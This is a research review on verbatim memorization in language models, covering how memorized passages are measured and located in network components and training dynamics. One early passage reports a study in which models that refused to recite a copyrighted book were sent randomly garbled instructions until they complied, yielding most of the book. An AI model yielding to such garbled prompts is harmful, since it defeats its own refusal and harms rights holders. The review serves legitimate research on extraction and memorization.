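# Verbatim memorization in language models: dedicated components or general machinery

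## What verbatim memorization is and how researchers look for its location

Verbatim memorization is a language model's ability to reproduce a long stretch of its training text exactly, given a suitable prompt. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Most of its output matches nothing in its training data beyond a phrase or two, but it can reproduce some passages word for word, even for pages. Researchers disagree about how the network does this. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) singled out one component of a small model, an attention head that responds to rare words, while researchers at the Stanford AI Lab concluded that recall uses the same machinery as the model's general abilities.

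Whether recall depends on dedicated components or general machinery matters most to anyone who wants to remove memorized passages from a model. A developer can delete components that do little besides recall and keep the rest of the model, but deleting components that also produce ordinary sentences makes the model worse at producing them.

Commercial models can memorize nearly whole books. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial systems. They gave each system the opening sentence or so of a book, told it to continue the text exactly, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Grok 3 returned 70.3%, counting only near-exact runs of at least 100 words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused the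 plain request, so the researchers sent randomly garbled versions of the instruction until each model complied. Claude then produced 95.8% of the book, while GPT-4.1 produced 4.0% and stopped after the first chapter. These figures come from the best single runs. Most of the books tested were ones that another model had already memorized heavily, and most of the tests on copyrighted books still yielded 10% or less. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, measured 200 books in models with downloadable weights and also found that memorization varied enormously between books and between models.

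Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits that accuse generative AI of infringement. One open legal question is whether a model's weights contain a copy of a book. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy only where the book is straightforward to extract. Under that test, the text's location in the network would matter less to a judge than to an engineer.

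### The parts of the model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words; 50 tokens are about 37 English words. The models discussed here are all transformers. For each token position, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which initially represents the token itself. The model's layers then read from the residual stream and add to it, one after another.

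Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to the current one, and each head has its own pattern of where to copy from. The MLP processes each position separately and holds a large share of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Its individual units are called neurons. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so layer 1 is the second layer.

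After the last layer the model converts the vector at the current position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding means always taking the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same output each time. Chatbots more often draw the next token at random according to the probabilities. The chance of drawing an entire continuation $y_1, \dots, y_L$ after a prompt $p$ is then a product:

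$$P(y_1,\dots,y_L \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(y_t \mid p, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

### Counting memorized passages

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization from extraction, which other writers often conflate. Memorization means that a model's weights hold a passage in some form, while extraction concerns the model's outputs. Researchers can directly observe only the outputs, so most of them define memorization in terms of extraction.

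A sequence usually counts as memorized verbatim if it is k-extractable, meaning that the model, given the sequence's first k tokens, produces the next k exactly under greedy decoding. Much of the work on where memorization is located uses Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, and sets k to 32. Other work commonly sets k to 50.

Length matters because a good model can guess short continuations. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from entries that postdate that data. Given a 50-token prompt, the model completed the next 10 tokens correctly for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the later ones, which it cannot have memorized. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and close to zero. The 32-token lists for Pythia lie somewhere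 between these two cases, and some of their entries are presumably text that any capable model would have guessed.

The definition also misses some memorized text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give a passage of *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 1 13B reproduces exactly about one time in seven when it samples at random. Greedy decoding gives a slightly different continuation, so the passage does not count as memorized under the standard test. Exact-match results can also change when the model does not. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, reran sequences from a published list of 32-extractable text and failed to reproduce 10–20% of them. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, and they suspect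 the cause was tiny numerical differences between computers.

This fragility affects every experiment that removes part of a model and counts the passages it can still reproduce. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability 0.95, provided that everything before it was right. The chance of 32 correct tokens in a row is 0.95³², or about 19%. At 0.99 per token the chance is 72%, and at 0.999 it is 97%. So an intervention that lowers the per-token rate from 0.999 to 0.95 reduces the number of reproduced passages by about four-fifths, even though the model still gets 19 out of 20 tokens right when the preceding text is correct.

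Perplexity, the standard check for side effects, is less sensitive to small drops in token probability than the number of reproduced passages is. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower values mean better prediction. If the probability of each correct token in a passage falls from 0.999 to 0.95, perplexity on that passage rises only from 1.001 to 1.053. Slight general harm to a model can therefore cause a large fall in reproduced passages and a small rise in perplexity, which looks like the result of removing only memorization.

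Models are often nearly certain of memorized text, and under greedy decoding a token survives as long as it remains the most probable one. Its probability can therefore drop from 0.999 to 0.6 without changing the output. Errors may also cluster. If 5 passages in 100 go completely wrong and the other 95 stay intact, token accuracy and the share of surviving passages are both 95%. The 19% figure assumes that errors are spread evenly. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to measure accuracy token by token, and ideally repeat the measurement after removing an equal number of parts at random.

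### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

A model can reproduce text exactly in more than one way. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts the 32-extractable sequences of the Pythia models into three groups. Recitation covers sequences with more than five copies in the training data, such as software licences, Bible verses and web-page boilerplate. Reconstruction covers text that a model could complete from a pattern without ever having seen it, such as a repeated phrase or a list whose numbers go up by one. Recollection covers the remaining sequences, which have five copies or fewer and no such pattern.

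The boundary is set at six copies because perplexity differs most between memorized and unmemorized sequences at that point. For heavily copied text, perplexity hardly differs between the two. Recitation accounts for most memorized sequences at every model size, but recollection grows fastest, from 4.49% of them in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter model.

Text that a model reconstructs from a pattern, rather than recalls, distorts the search for where memorization happens in the network. If the sample is full of number patterns, a component that continues such patterns will look essential to "memorized" text even though it stores no passage. Eichin and colleagues therefore dropped repetitive sequences and code before looking for locations.

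Such filters are coarse. Prashanth and colleagues' filter recognizes only repeating and incrementing patterns, and they report that much of the recollected code follows other templates. Copies are also hard to count, because a passage with few exact copies in the training data may have many partial ones. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, searched one training collection for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up". Exact runs of 25 words covered 56.4% of the song and runs of five words covered 94.2%, spread over at least 147 documents. The lyrics appeared in a Python file and a restaurant review, among other places.

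### Where the mechanism sits, and what else it does

People often merge two questions about location. The first is whether the mechanism is localized, meaning confined to a small, identifiable set of heads, neurons, weights or weight directions, or distributed across much of the model. The second is whether it is dedicated, meaning the model uses it for memorized text and little else, or shared with ordinary prediction. Any combination of answers is possible. Suppose a twelve-layer model recites a software licence.

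If head 7 of layer 3 has a large effect on the model's recall of the licence and almost none on other text, that recall is localized and dedicated, and a developer can remove it by zeroing the head.

The licence and every stock phrase in English might instead depend on the same attention head, which carries the previous token forward. The mechanism would then be localized but shared. The head would be easy to find, but removing it would stop the model from reproducing either the licence or phrases like "in spite of".

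Thousands of weights scattered across all twelve layers could also each make the licence text slightly more likely and have no effect on any other text. The memorization would then be both distributed and dedicated, and removing it would be harmless if anyone could find all the weights.

Finally, the model may have no components dedicated to the licence, only a general ability to produce legal English that training on many copies has sharpened at each step. Recall is then distributed and shared, or entangled, so there is no separate component to remove.

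How widely memorization is spread across a model is a separate question from whether the components involved are dedicated to it. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), for example, describes memorization as distributed across attention because removing different sets of heads reduced it by similar amounts. This result does not show whether those heads also do other work that the model needs.

Whether a function looks localized depends on the units researchers examine. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained small recurrent networks on eleven cognitive tasks and tried to disable one task without harming another. In one type of network, removing the neurons most specialized for either of two tasks damaged the other so much that the study's index of clean separation was 0.00. They then rotated the coordinates so that each axis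 was a mixture of neurons, and removed axes instead. The index rose to 0.37, and to 0.47 with a less restricted transformation. The two tasks used separate directions spread across the same neurons. These were not language models, but the same reasoning applies to them, so failing to find memorization neurons does not rule out memorization directions.

Saha and colleagues borrow their standard of proof, double dissociation, from neuroscience. It requires that damage to one part impair function A and spare function B, and that damage to another part do the reverse. Experiments on memorization often show only the first half, in which recall collapses while ordinary prediction holds up. That half is weak evidence by itself because exact match requires every token to be correct, so general damage also impairs recall first.

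"Dedicated" can also refer either to parts that serve memorized text in general or to parts that serve a single passage. Chang and colleagues found in 2024 that removing the neurons located for one memorized sequence often disturbs other memorized sequences, according to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025).

### Three ways of looking

Gradient attribution requires the least computation of these methods. The researcher computes how fast the model's loss on a passage would change if each weight, or each internal signal, moved by a tiny amount. A single backward pass covers every part of the network, which makes the method good for listing parts that might be involved in recall. It is less good for confirming their involvement, because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and deleting a head is a large one. Where the model is already almost certain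 of every token, the loss is nearly flat and the gradients are small, even in parts that recall depends on.

Ablation means zeroing or replacing a part of the model to see what stops working. It tests effects that gradients only predict. But zero is rarely a neutral value, because later layers may never have received it from that part during training and can go wrong for that reason alone. *reward-lens* (2026), which documents a software library for this kind of work, warns that zeroing in particular can push a model outside its normal range. Replacing the part's output with its average over many texts is somewhat less disruptive. A random control also helps separate the effect of losing specific weights from the effect of losing any weights at all. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) uses one, comparing the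 intact model with a model that has lost targeted weights and another that has lost random weights.

The test can also miss a part that matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads, which contribute little until another head fails and then take over much of its job. In one case, they made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces an internal state with one computed on another input or by another model. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal states, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one state replaced by the saved version. If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, that state carried information about the landmark. Both prompts are English sentences about a place, so the result doesn't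 reflect machinery for English or for places in general. This control is the method's main advantage over ablation, but how well it works depends on the second input. The Stanford AI Lab researchers applied the method to the first sentence of *Harry Potter*, swapping in states from randomly chosen prompts and checking whether the model still continued with "thank you very much". A random prompt differs in topic, grammar and much else, so a broken continuation shows that the state mattered but not which information in it mattered.

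The direction of the swap also affects what it tests. Replacing a state in an intact run with its disrupted version tests whether the intact state is necessary, and the reverse swap tests whether that state is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. These tests can disagree. If recall needs heads A and B together, disrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either head is enough on its own, recall survives the disruption of one head, and restoring one after both are disrupted brings it back.

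None of this yet shows where the text is stored. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the problem with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 turns the combination into "Prize". Disrupting the head makes the completion fail, so the head is necessary. But the head only copies a word from one position to the next, as it would for any other pair of words, and the association itself is stored in the neuron.

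Something close to this happens in very small real networks. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random strings of 100 bits, which contain no pattern to learn, and switched to a new set of strings halfway through. By the end, the models had forgotten the first set. The researchers then combined the final attention weights with the MLP weights saved just before the switch. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the first set better than chance. Its attention weights had since been trained on other strings, so at least part of the stored content was in the MLP. Attention was still necessary, because models never learned the strings when the researchers held their attention weights at zero.

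A method that finds necessary parts could therefore lead a developer to the head that carries the prompt's words when the passage is stored elsewhere. Researchers have found a similar mismatch for facts. Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that the layers where causal tests locate a fact do not predict where editing it succeeds. *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (2025) takes this result as a challenge to the idea that edits need precise localization.

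## One attention head that responds to rare words in GPT-Neo 125M

If locating a fact in a network is a poor guide to editing it, the same may be true of a memorized paragraph. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr and colleagues looked for the weights most involved in recall in a small model, GPT-Neo 125M, then fine-tuned only those weights to see whether the model would stop reciting. The search led them to head 2 in layer 1, which they call a "memorization head".

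Earlier work gave some reason to expect a result in the lower layers. Haviv, Cohen and colleagues collected 814 English idioms for *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (2022), such as "play it by ear", whose last word is very hard to guess without having met the phrase. They gave GPT-2 and BERT, two older language models, each idiom without its last word, and converted the residual stream after each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. When a model completed an idiom correctly, the early layers moved the right word to the top of the ranking, but its probability stayed low until the upper layers raised it.

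Haviv and colleagues also zeroed MLP units, in up to three consecutive layers at a time, on 100 idioms that GPT-2 had memorized. This often changed the answer in early layers but rarely in upper ones. The pattern was clearest when they zeroed all but the ten strongest units in each layer, which would probably damage most predictions, memorized or not. The experiment also covered only MLPs and single words, so it gave no direct evidence about attention heads or long passages.

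### The paragraphs and the prefix test

GPT-Neo 125M has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and its training data, the Pile, is public. Stoehr and colleagues took 13,450 paragraphs from the Pile, each 100 tokens long. They prompted the model with the first 50 tokens, used greedy decoding, and counted how many of the next 50 tokens it got right before its first mistake. The model reproduced all 50 tokens for 442 paragraphs. It matched ten or fewer for 12,422 paragraphs, which became the non-memorized set, and the remaining 586 fell in between.

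Both sets come from the training data, but the model reproduces only the memorized set. That set is also unrepresentative of ordinary English. Although the researchers had removed paragraphs containing words such as "license" and "copyright", the five memorized examples they print are two pieces of web-page code, sign-up forms for newsletters from *TIME* and *The Nation*, and a notice about Major League Baseball's trademarks. Most of these would presumably count as recitation in Prashanth and colleagues' scheme, since such text appears on many pages.

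To find which parts of the prompt recall depends on, the researchers first replaced one of the 50 prompt tokens with a random token, let the model continue, and repeated this for every position. In the *TIME* form, when they replaced the word "email" about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, 45 of the 50 matching tokens no longer matched. Other memorized paragraphs also had a few distinctive words, some of them very early in the prompt, whose replacement could disrupt the continuation.

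However, when the researchers compared 50 memorized paragraphs with 50 non-memorized ones, they found that a random replacement changed the continuation less, on average, if the model had memorized the paragraph. They suggest that when a paragraph is not memorized, other continuations are about as likely as the model's original one, so a small change is enough to make it switch. This explanation doesn't require special machinery for recall, since it applies wherever a model is nearly certain of each token.

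The scoring rule also exaggerates some of the damage, because it stops counting at the first mistake. The prompt for *The Nation*'s form ends just before the words "three actions in your inbox every week". After the researchers changed a token in the prompt, the model began with "03 in your inbox every week" instead, then reproduced the rest of the printed continuation word for word. The rule counts this as an almost total loss. The phrase about three actions also appears earlier in the prompt, so the model could have copied the start of its continuation from there instead of recalling it.

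### Scoring the weights

Words in the prompt can trigger recall, but the memorized text has to be stored in the weights. To search the weights, Stoehr and colleagues treated each attention head as four matrices. The query and key matrices determine which earlier positions the head copies from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies. Including the two MLP matrices, each layer has 50 matrices, and the whole model has 600.

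Each matrix received a score. The researchers computed the model's loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the last 50 tokens of a paragraph and took the gradient with respect to every weight. The score of matrix $c$ in layer $l$ is the largest absolute gradient of any weight in it:

$$s_{l,c} = \max_{d}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_{l,c,d}}\right|$$

A single steep weight is enough to give a matrix a high score, even if the loss hardly depends on the others.

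They averaged these scores over 50 memorized and 50 non-memorized paragraphs, but their descriptions of the result conflict. The abstract says that memorized paragraphs have larger gradients in the lower layers than non-memorized ones, while the caption of the main figure associates them with lower absolute gradients in those layers. The body of the paper and a supplementary figure support a more modest claim: memorized paragraphs produce smaller gradients overall, but a larger share of their gradient is in the lower layers. The smaller total is expected for text that the model predicts with near certainty. The shift toward lower layers is more interesting, and it grew smoothly as the number of matching tokens rose from a few to all 50.

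A steep gradient on memorized text could belong to a weight that all text needs. The researchers therefore added a contrastive objective, a quantity that combines the two things a developer would want from an edit. For a memorized paragraph $x^{M}$ and a batch of non-memorized paragraphs $x^{N}$, it is

$$\mathrm{CO}(\theta) = -\mathcal{L}(x^{M};\theta) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta}(x^{N}),\, p_{\theta_0}(x^{N})\big)$$

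where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $p$ for the model's predictions. Lower values are better. The first term falls as the loss on the memorized paragraph rises, that is, as the model forgets it. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the predictions on the other paragraphs have moved from the original ones, and it is zero if they have not moved. The researchers computed the gradient of this objective for 50 memorized paragraphs and scored the matrices again. The value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 stood out under both the plain loss and the contrastive objective.

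These two results are nearly the same. Before any fine-tuning, $\theta$ equals $\theta_0$, so the KL term is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. The entire gradient therefore comes from the memorized paragraph, and the contrastive score matches the plain score apart from differences in how the researchers combined the paragraphs. Neither score penalizes weights that also matter for other text, so neither can show that head 2 is dedicated to recall.

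### Fine-tuning one weight in a thousand

The KL term takes effect once the weights change, as they did in the next experiment. Stoehr and colleagues selected the 0.1% of weights (at most about 125,000) with the largest gradients under the contrastive objective, froze the rest, and took ten training steps. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on all the weights and on a random 0.1%.

Fine-tuning only the selected weights removed the most memorized text and did the least damage to the model's continuations of other paragraphs. Fine-tuning all the weights did worse on both measures, and fine-tuning a random 0.1% of them did not achieve the desired result at all.

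The failure of the random weights is less informative than it looks. The optimizer the researchers used, Adam, rescales each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients, so in the first step every unfrozen weight moves by roughly the same small amount $\eta$. If $S$ is the set of unfrozen weights and $g_i$ is the gradient of weight $i$, the loss on the memorized paragraph rises by about

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \eta \sum_{i \in S} |g_i|$$

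The weights with the largest gradients maximize this sum among all sets of the same size, so they would outperform a random set on any paragraph, memorized or not. The paper doesn't include a more informative control, which would use the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients for a non-memorized paragraph to change the model's continuation of it, then compare the side effects.

The comparison with full fine-tuning is harder to explain by the same arithmetic, because changing all the weights should raise the loss even more. Yet changing only the small set removed more memorized text and disturbed other text less. So changing a small fraction of the weights is enough to stop the model from reciting a paragraph when it receives the original prompt. The model may still store the paragraph, however, and *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024),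 the Stanford study mentioned earlier, retested the method with altered prompts.

The experiment also does not isolate head 2, because the researchers chose the weights from across the whole model. Later descriptions have blurred this point. For example, Eichin and colleagues describe the GPT-Neo result as fine-tuning one attention head. In their own work, they could stop recall in Pythia models of up to a billion parameters by intervening on a single head.

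In a second version of the experiment, Stoehr and colleagues tried to replace a memorized continuation instead of suppressing it. The new target was the text the model had produced after they changed a word in the prompt. This worked less well than unlearning, and fine-tuning the selected 0.1% only matched full fine-tuning. Across the prefix test and both fine-tuning experiments, they found it difficult to remove memorized paragraphs without changing the others.

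### A bag of rare words

To see what head 2 responds to, the researchers computed gradients again, this time with respect to the head's internal signals at each position in the prompt. In the *TIME* form, head 2 had large gradients at "Subscribe" and "Washington", while most other heads in the layer had theirs at neighbouring tokens such as "of" and the full stop. The attention pattern was similar. When the model produces its first new token, head 2 copies mainly from words like "Subscribe", "Washington", "email" and "offers", while heads 3 to 11 copy mainly from punctuation and common words. "Email" is also the word whose replacement had made the model reproduce 45 fewer tokens of the passage.

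To check the pattern on the whole collection, they ranked the tokens in each prompt from rarest to most common in the corpus and added up the attention each head gave to each rank. For head 2, attention and frequency had a correlation of −0.97, which means it favored rare tokens more consistently than any other head they compared.

That correlation is computed from totals over thousands of paragraphs. Summing removes most of the variation between them, so the correlation doesn't show how reliably the head picks out the rarest word in any one prompt. Ties also affect it, because repeated tokens share a rank, which leaves the highest ranks empty in many prompts and lowers their totals for every head. The contrast between head 2 and the other heads is better evidence than the coefficient, and it supports the claim that head 2 responds to rare words.

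Stoehr and colleagues hypothesized from this that the model might compute a signature of each paragraph, an unordered "bag of its rare words", and use it as a lookup key to find the paragraph among those it has stored. If so, head 2 would help build the key, and the text itself could be stored anywhere in the network, including the MLPs.

They offer this as a guess, and their evidence does not establish it. They computed the −0.97 over all 13,450 paragraphs, 92% of which belong to the non-memorized set, so the head attends to rare words whether or not the model goes on to recall the paragraph. They do not report switching the head off and counting how many of the 442 paragraphs the model still recalls, which would have been the most direct test of the head's importance. They also did not test whether a scrambled prompt with the same rare words produces the same key, as it should if order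 does not matter.

Heads like this one also appear in translation models. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied models that translate English into Russian, German and French. In each, one head in the first layer contributed far more to the output than its neighbours, and it attended to the rarest words in the sentence. In a model trained on film subtitles, this head attended to the single rarest token in 66% of sentences and to one of the two rarest in 83%, excluding sentences made up only of very common words. When Voita and colleagues pruned the encoder, which processes the English sentence, from 48 heads to 17, a head with this function remained. Translating a new sentence does not require reciting memorized text, but rare words carry much of the information in a text, so a head that collects them should be useful for many kinds of prediction.

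In a later study, Huang and colleagues trained models on planted passages and on shuffled versions of them. In most comparisons, the models memorized the shuffled versions less well. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that recall involves more than retrieval by unique identifiers, because the shuffled text contained the same rare words in even stranger combinations. But recall can be poor even when the lookup key works perfectly if the content is hard to store, and shuffled text is harder to store than English.

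The other study supports the general idea of a key, though its key doesn't depend on rare words. Nguyen and colleagues, whose one-layer models memorized random strings of bits, tested what the attention heads pass on to the MLP. They showed a partly trained model 1,000 new strings, recorded the attention heads' output at 25 positions in each, and trained a linear classifier to identify the string from the output at a single position. The classifier was right more than 80% of the time from early in training. When it used the MLP's output instead, its accuracy stayed well below 50%. The heads had learned to read from fixed sets of positions, which gives the MLP much the same information about a string wherever the model is in it.

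This is a lookup key in Stoehr and colleagues' sense, and Nguyen and colleagues found that it helps with storage. They froze the attention weights at many points during training and trained only the MLP on new strings. The better the classifier could identify strings from the attention output, the better the MLP memorized them. But strings of bits have no rare words, and the heads produced usable codes even for strings outside the training set. In these models, general machinery that works for any new string produces the key, and only the stored content is specific. If GPT-Neo works the same way, head 2 could be essential to recall without being dedicated to it. That is very uncertain, because a one-layer model trained on random bits doesn't have to learn grammar or meaning at the same time.

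### The rest of the network

Stoehr and colleagues write that memorization is spread across many layers and components, with head 2 standing out. In their appendix, they also identify, for each memorized paragraph, the prompt token whose replacement did the most harm to the memorized continuation and the first output token that changed as a result. The activation gradients at these two positions were large in the queries and keys of layer 2, one layer above the supposed memorization head.

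The researchers also tried activation patching. They ran the model on the original prompt and on a version with one token changed, swapped internal states between the runs in both directions at that token's position, and measured the change in loss at the first affected output token. Changing only one token makes this a tight comparison. They report that patching identified different components from those they had found with gradients, although they write in their limitations section that their different methods agree.

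The disagreement does not rule out head 2. A head that carries "email" forward to the end of the prompt writes its output there, so swapping outputs at the position of "email" could miss it. Still, patching was the only method in the study that changed internal states directly, and it did not confirm the head's role.

Other researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same paper. Huang and colleagues cite it as an example of the view that recall has dedicated components. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, cite it as showing that memorization cannot be localized to any part of the transformer. They then ran their own experiment on two larger GPT-Neo models and on Pythia models of 1.4 to 12 billion parameters. In one layer at a time, they stopped attention from copying information between positions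 by making every position attend only to itself. They left the MLPs unchanged.

Doing this in the last quarter of GPT-Neo 1.3B's layers sharply reduced recall of memorized passages and barely affected benchmark scores. Doing it in early layers eliminated nearly all recall, but benchmark scores also fell to chance and the model no longer wrote coherent text. Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the deeper layers is mainly responsible for memorization, which is nearly the reverse of the result for GPT-Neo 125M.

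The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Menta and colleagues explain the collapse by arguing that a disturbance in an early layer can grow through the later ones. If so, their early-layer tests cannot show whether memorized text depends on anything special in those layers, because memorization failed along with everything else. A single head in layer 1 is also a much smaller target than all the attention in a layer.

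Slight general damage could also explain their late-layer result, because exact recall fails before other abilities. Scores on their two language-understanding benchmarks fell more than scores on reasoning questions, which suggests that at least some of the layers they switched off also contribute to ordinary prediction. Switching off the layers also had less effect on recall in larger Pythia models.

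## Tracing memorization through the training of the Pythia models

The GPT-Neo experiments all examined finished models, in which the gradients on memorized text are small. Eichin and colleagues instead studied the training process to find which weight updates build up the memory of a passage, which weaken it, and in which layers this happens.

Eichin and colleagues chose the Pythia models because anyone can reconstruct their training. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) published the training data in order, along with 154 checkpoints of each model, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Each of the 143,000 steps in a full run processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens and updates the weights once. Eichin and colleagues analyzed six models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and looked most closely at Pythia-1B, which has one billion.

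### Splitting a change in loss into three factors

When a training step changes the weights, the loss on any given passage $x$ changes too. The method splits that change into contributions. Each sequence in the batch makes one, and so do two parts of the optimizer: momentum, which carries over earlier gradients, and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly toward zero. Each contribution is a product of three factors:

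$$\mathcal{I}(x) = -\,\lVert\Phi(x)\rVert \; \lVert u\rVert \; \cos\big(\Phi(x),\,u\big)$$

$\Phi(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on the passage, averaged along the path from the old weights to the new ones. Its length is the sensitivity, which measures how strongly the loss responds to changes in the weights. The vector $u$ is what one source subtracts from the weights, and its length is the update size. The cosine is the alignment between the two vectors, which is positive if the update lowers the loss on the passage, negative if it raises the loss, and zero if it leaves the loss unchanged.

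Suppose a model has only two weights, and the loss on a passage rises by 3 for each unit added to the first and by 4 for each unit added to the second. The sensitivity is the length of the vector (3, 4), which is 5. When the model trains on a copy of the passage, the optimizer lowers the first weight by 0.003 and the second by 0.001. The loss falls by 3 × 0.003 + 4 × 0.001 = 0.013. In the formula, the update size is about 0.0032 and the cosine is 0.82.

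Training on an unrelated text then raises the first weight by 0.004 and lowers the second by 0.001. The loss on the passage rises by 0.012 − 0.004 = 0.008, and the cosine is −0.39, so the model has forgotten a little of the passage. Training on another text raises the first weight by 0.004 and lowers the second by 0.003. This is the largest update so far, but its two effects on the passage's loss cancel, so the loss does not change and the cosine is zero.

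A passage's self-alignment is the cosine between its gradient and the update from its own copy. It would be almost exactly 1 if the optimizer followed the gradient. But Pythia's optimizer, a variant of Adam called AdamW, takes smaller steps on weights whose recent gradients were large. In the example, recent gradients on the second weight were four times as large as those on the first, so the second weight moved less relative to its slope than the first did. Self-alignment therefore depends partly on how unevenly the optimizer rescales its steps on the weights that a passage uses, which makes it harder to interpret.

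### The 128 passages

Eichin and colleagues drew 32 recited and 32 recollected sequences for each model from a public list of its memorized text. They added two control groups of 32 sequences each that the finished model does not reproduce. Each sequence in the first group has more than five copies in the training data, and each in the second has five or fewer. All sequences are 64 tokens long.

At 33 checkpoints, the study inserted the passages into a batch of other text from the Pile and computed the update that would have followed. It did not use the steps at which the model was actually trained on each passage, so the results describe what an appearance of the passage would have done at that checkpoint. A passage with three copies in the training data gets as many simulated appearances as one with thousands.

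The published checkpoints also lack the optimizer's internal records, which the formula needs. Eichin and colleagues estimated the size of recent gradients from 256 other sequences, and they expect this to distort the updates by only about 4% under standard assumptions. Leaving out momentum is a bigger omission, because with Pythia's settings a real step is about one-tenth new gradient and nine-tenths a running average of earlier gradients. Those earlier gradients come from ordinary training batches similar to the one they measured, so leaving them out may not change the averages much. They acknowledge that both choices could bias the results.

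### Separation within the first 1% of training

Loss on the recited passages had diverged from loss on the controls by step 256, and loss on the recollected passages had done so by step 1,000, 0.7% of the way through training. By step 10,000 the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in memorized passages, almost twice the share for the controls. Exact recall lagged behind token accuracy because a single wrong token makes a passage fail.

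Around the same step, the model's score on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, first plateaued. So memorization developed alongside basic competence in English, or before it.

Studies that count whole passages also find that memorization starts early. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) looked at the text that the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model read in about the first 16% of training. By then, the model could already reproduce half of the sequences from that text that the finished model could reproduce. In *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, Leybzon and Kervadec (2024) followed 1.2 million sequences through 112 checkpoints of another open model, OLMo-7B. The final model reproduced 26,423 of them, and half of these first became extractable within the first 6% of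 training. The trends were similar but weaker in Pythia-6.9B.

For recollected passages, though, step 1,000 is too early for much memorization. By then the model has been trained on about 2.1 billion tokens, or 1% of the deduplicated Pile, and a passage with five copies has only about a 5% chance of having appeared. Memory of the passages therefore cannot explain what set most of them apart from the controls at that stage.

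They may be easier to predict, or resemble text that had appeared many times in training. Prashanth and colleagues found that recollected prose is often legal or liturgical, and conjecture that the model learns the slight differences between versions of a common text. *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, by Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025), also argues that pattern recognition drives memorization. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that some of the sequences models memorize during fine-tuning have a low loss before it begins.

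Eichin and colleagues' attempt to predict memorization fits this reading. They trained linear classifiers to tell the 64 memorized passages from the 64 controls, using measurements from one checkpoint at a time. Up to step 256, accuracy was 67–69% whichever measurements they used, although the model had read only about a quarter of 1% of the data. At step 10,000, accuracy was 84.4% with the loss alone and 90.6% when they added sensitivity, update size and alignment, a gain of eight passages out of 128. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, adding these measurements raised accuracy from 77.3% to 88.3%, a gain of 14 passages.

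Self-alignment also differed between the groups from the start. For most of training it was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for both control groups. Even the controls' value is high, because two unrelated directions in a network with hundreds of millions of weights have a cosine very close to zero. Eichin and colleagues consider self-alignment one reason that memorized passages pull ahead. But it added little to the classifier once the loss was included, and since the gap was there from the start, it may be another sign that some texts are easier to fit.

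### Why recited text needs repetition

From step 256 onward, updates from the rest of the training data tended to raise the loss on recited passages, and this effect grew until the end of training. Weight decay also worked against them. For recollected passages and both control groups, the average alignment with other data stayed near zero. Eichin and colleagues conclude that other text keeps overwriting the recited passages, so the model needs to see them again to restore them. In their account, recollected passages occupy directions in weight space that other updates mostly don't affect.

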